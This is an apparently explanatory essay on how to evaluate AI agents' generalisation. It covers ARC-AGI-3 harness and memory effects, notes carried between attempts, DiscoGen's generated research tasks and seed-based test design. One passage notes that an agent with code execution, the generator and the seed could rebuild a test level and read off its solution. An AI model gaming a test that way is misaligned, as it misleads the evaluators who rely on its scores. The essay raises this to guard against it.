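GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon but scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap is partly because its training had covered Pokémon and it had trouble learning an unfamiliar game. The harness also caused it to lose information it had already seen.

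After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its actions and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. These scores are higher than 7.78% because they come from the public games. With the new harness, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

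OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with its setup. ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude companies' own settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes two scores. The standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses during a game. The provider adapter uses the memory features the developer designed for its model. The table shows the best score with each setup.

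| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal, except Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's main list. That list doesn't show which harness was used, but its scores for the other models match their adapter scores.

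Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so the ranking depends on the harness, much as the ranking of exploration bonuses depended on whether the maps changed. The adapter contains no information about the games, so its large effect means that the models could work out the rules but often lost track of them. For someone choosing a model for a product, the most relevant score is the one obtained with the memory features the product will use.

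Scores from a harness written for one benchmark are harder to interpret, because its designers may have built in their own knowledge of the games. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan with it. It scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But if a game's first score was below 80, they ran it again with the stronger model and kept the higher score. Like reporting the best of several checkpoints, keeping the higher of two scores raises the average even if the second model is no stronger.

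Such results are better evidence about the method than about how well it will perform on unfamiliar games. By late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also listed a system that scored 100% on the public games, months before any model reached that score on the hidden ones.

Tools also change the comparison with people. In one setup, Astra could run its own code and wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

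### Notes kept between attempts

An agent with frozen weights can still learn if it keeps notes. Suppose an agent can't read the arrows in the five-junction maze and guesses at every turn. If it plays level 7 repeatedly and writes down each mistake, every failed attempt reveals one more correct turn, so it is certain to succeed by the sixth attempt. Without notes, its chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts is 17%.

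If each attempt takes place on a new level, notes about earlier turns don't help, and the agent's chance of success stays at 3.1% per attempt. But if the agent can see the arrows and doesn't yet know what they mean, it could match the arrow follower's 77.4% success rate on new levels once it has noted that they show the correct turn.

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra's notes contained rules and unfinished plans, but also the coordinates of objects and controls. The rules can help on later levels of the same game, while most coordinates are useful only on the level they come from.

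An agent's notes play the same role as training, so the levels on which it wrote them count as training levels. Whether to erase the notes before testing depends on the claim being tested.

- If the claim is that the agent can handle a level it has never seen, the tester should erase the notes before every attempt, or else use a new level each time and report that the notes carried over. Notes made during an attempt can stay, since they are ordinary memory.
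- If the agent will work in one place for months, learning the layout is part of the job. The notes should stay, and so should the level.
- If the question is whether the agent learns general lessons, the tester should keep the notes and change the level. A second agent whose notes are erased each time provides the comparison.

In the last two cases, the report should give the score for each attempt in order, because the best score alone doesn't show how many attempts the agent made or how much it improved. Another useful check is to freeze the notes after some practice levels and give them to a fresh copy of the agent on held-out levels. If this copy does better than one without notes, the notes contain something that applies beyond the practice levels.

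*LLM Skirmish* is designed to measure learning across attempts. Models write programs that fight each other in five-round tournaments, and can revise their programs after each round. To measure improvement, the organisers simulated matches between all 125 programs the five models had written. This puts programs from every round against the same opponents, so a model can't appear to improve just because its rivals got worse. Win rates rose notably between rounds for four of the five models.

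Even after an agent's notes file is deleted, information from earlier attempts can survive in programs the agent wrote for the game, in a conversation stored by the model's provider, or in a prompt that someone improved after watching those attempts. Reloading a saved game also preserves information, because the agent returns to the same level knowing what lies ahead. Küttler and colleagues forbid reloading during tests. In Kenny's experiment, only general advice or code could have carried over to the third game, because the old maps no longer applied.

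### Training on generated tasks

Language-model agents can also overfit to the tasks used to improve them. This is a particular risk for agents that do machine learning research, because their benchmarks are small. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, list five such benchmarks, with between 7 and 75 tasks each. Some of those tasks have public solutions that may be in a model's training data or that an agent can find online.

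DiscoGen generates research tasks from a short configuration file. In one example, the agent has to design a network and a training objective for reinforcement learning. It can experiment with a simulated robot called Ant and the Atari game Freeway. The final algorithm is scored in two other environments, Pusher and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tune its algorithm to the test environments.

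If a research field has m replaceable parts of the algorithm, d datasets (or environments) and b variants of the code, the number of tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2^m − 1) · (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

The 2 is for the two ways to start (from a working algorithm or an empty file), and the 3 is for the three ways to score the result. The next bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one part for the agent to redesign. The last bracket is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one in each of the first two groups. Six parts, two variants and the four environments in the example give 37,800 tasks, while DiscoGen as a whole has about 100 billion.

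DiscoGen's 37,800 tasks are less varied than they might seem, because they all use the same four environments and six parts. New tasks are mostly new combinations of familiar elements, so they may resemble many the agent has practised on. The datasets are often familiar to the model too, since image collections such as CIFAR-10 appear throughout the research literature.

In a controlled experiment, Goldie and colleagues used randomly generated tasks to improve an agent's prompt automatically, and varied the number of tasks. Prompts developed on a wider range of tasks did better, both on the kinds of tasks DiscoGen could have generated during tuning and in research fields held out completely. The result in the held-out fields is stronger because repeated datasets or parts can't explain it. It matches what Cobbe and colleagues found when they added training levels in Procgen. The experiment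 changed only the prompt, though, so it is indirect evidence about training the model's weights on generated tasks.

Goldie and colleagues evaluated their agents on DiscoBench, a fixed set of tasks they chose by hand. They ran the tests before publishing the tasks, so no model could have trained on them. Later models might have, so testing those models will require new tasks.

### What a seed-based test can still establish

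A test on new seeds can still rule out a memorised layout if the generator is large and the agent can't find out the seed. The second condition is now needed because an agent that can run code and has both the generator and the seed could build the level and read off the solution. The seed, the random number generator and any saved games should therefore be on a machine that the agent can't access. If the list of test seeds is public, recordings of agents playing those levels can also end up in training data.

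New seeds can also show how much an agent's score depends on having seen the published levels. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a game's published levels and 60% of newly generated ones. The 30-percentage-point difference is a kind of generalisation gap, with the published levels in place of the training levels. It estimates the benefit of having seen the published levels only if the two sets are equally hard. Researchers can check this by testing both sets on people who have never played the game, or on an older model whose training data ends before the levels were published.

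The results apply to one model with one harness. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat many times, so a tester can measure how much results vary between levels but not between training runs. Testing on enough levels can also be expensive. Küttler and colleagues ask for an average over 1,000 episodes of NetHack, while a single ARC-AGI-3 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Results from only a handful of games have a large uncertainty.

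Testing whether an agent can learn rules requires changing them. The simplest design uses the same seeds twice, once with the ordinary rules and once with a single rule altered. In the five-junction maze, for example, the arrows could point the wrong way. An agent that trusts the guide and misreads 5% of arrows would then get through only by misreading all five, a chance of about one in three million (0.05⁵). If it keeps notes and plays a new level each time, its success rate should climb back towards 77.4% once it realises what has changed. The number of attempts this takes measures how fast it learns a rule that contradicts its training data.
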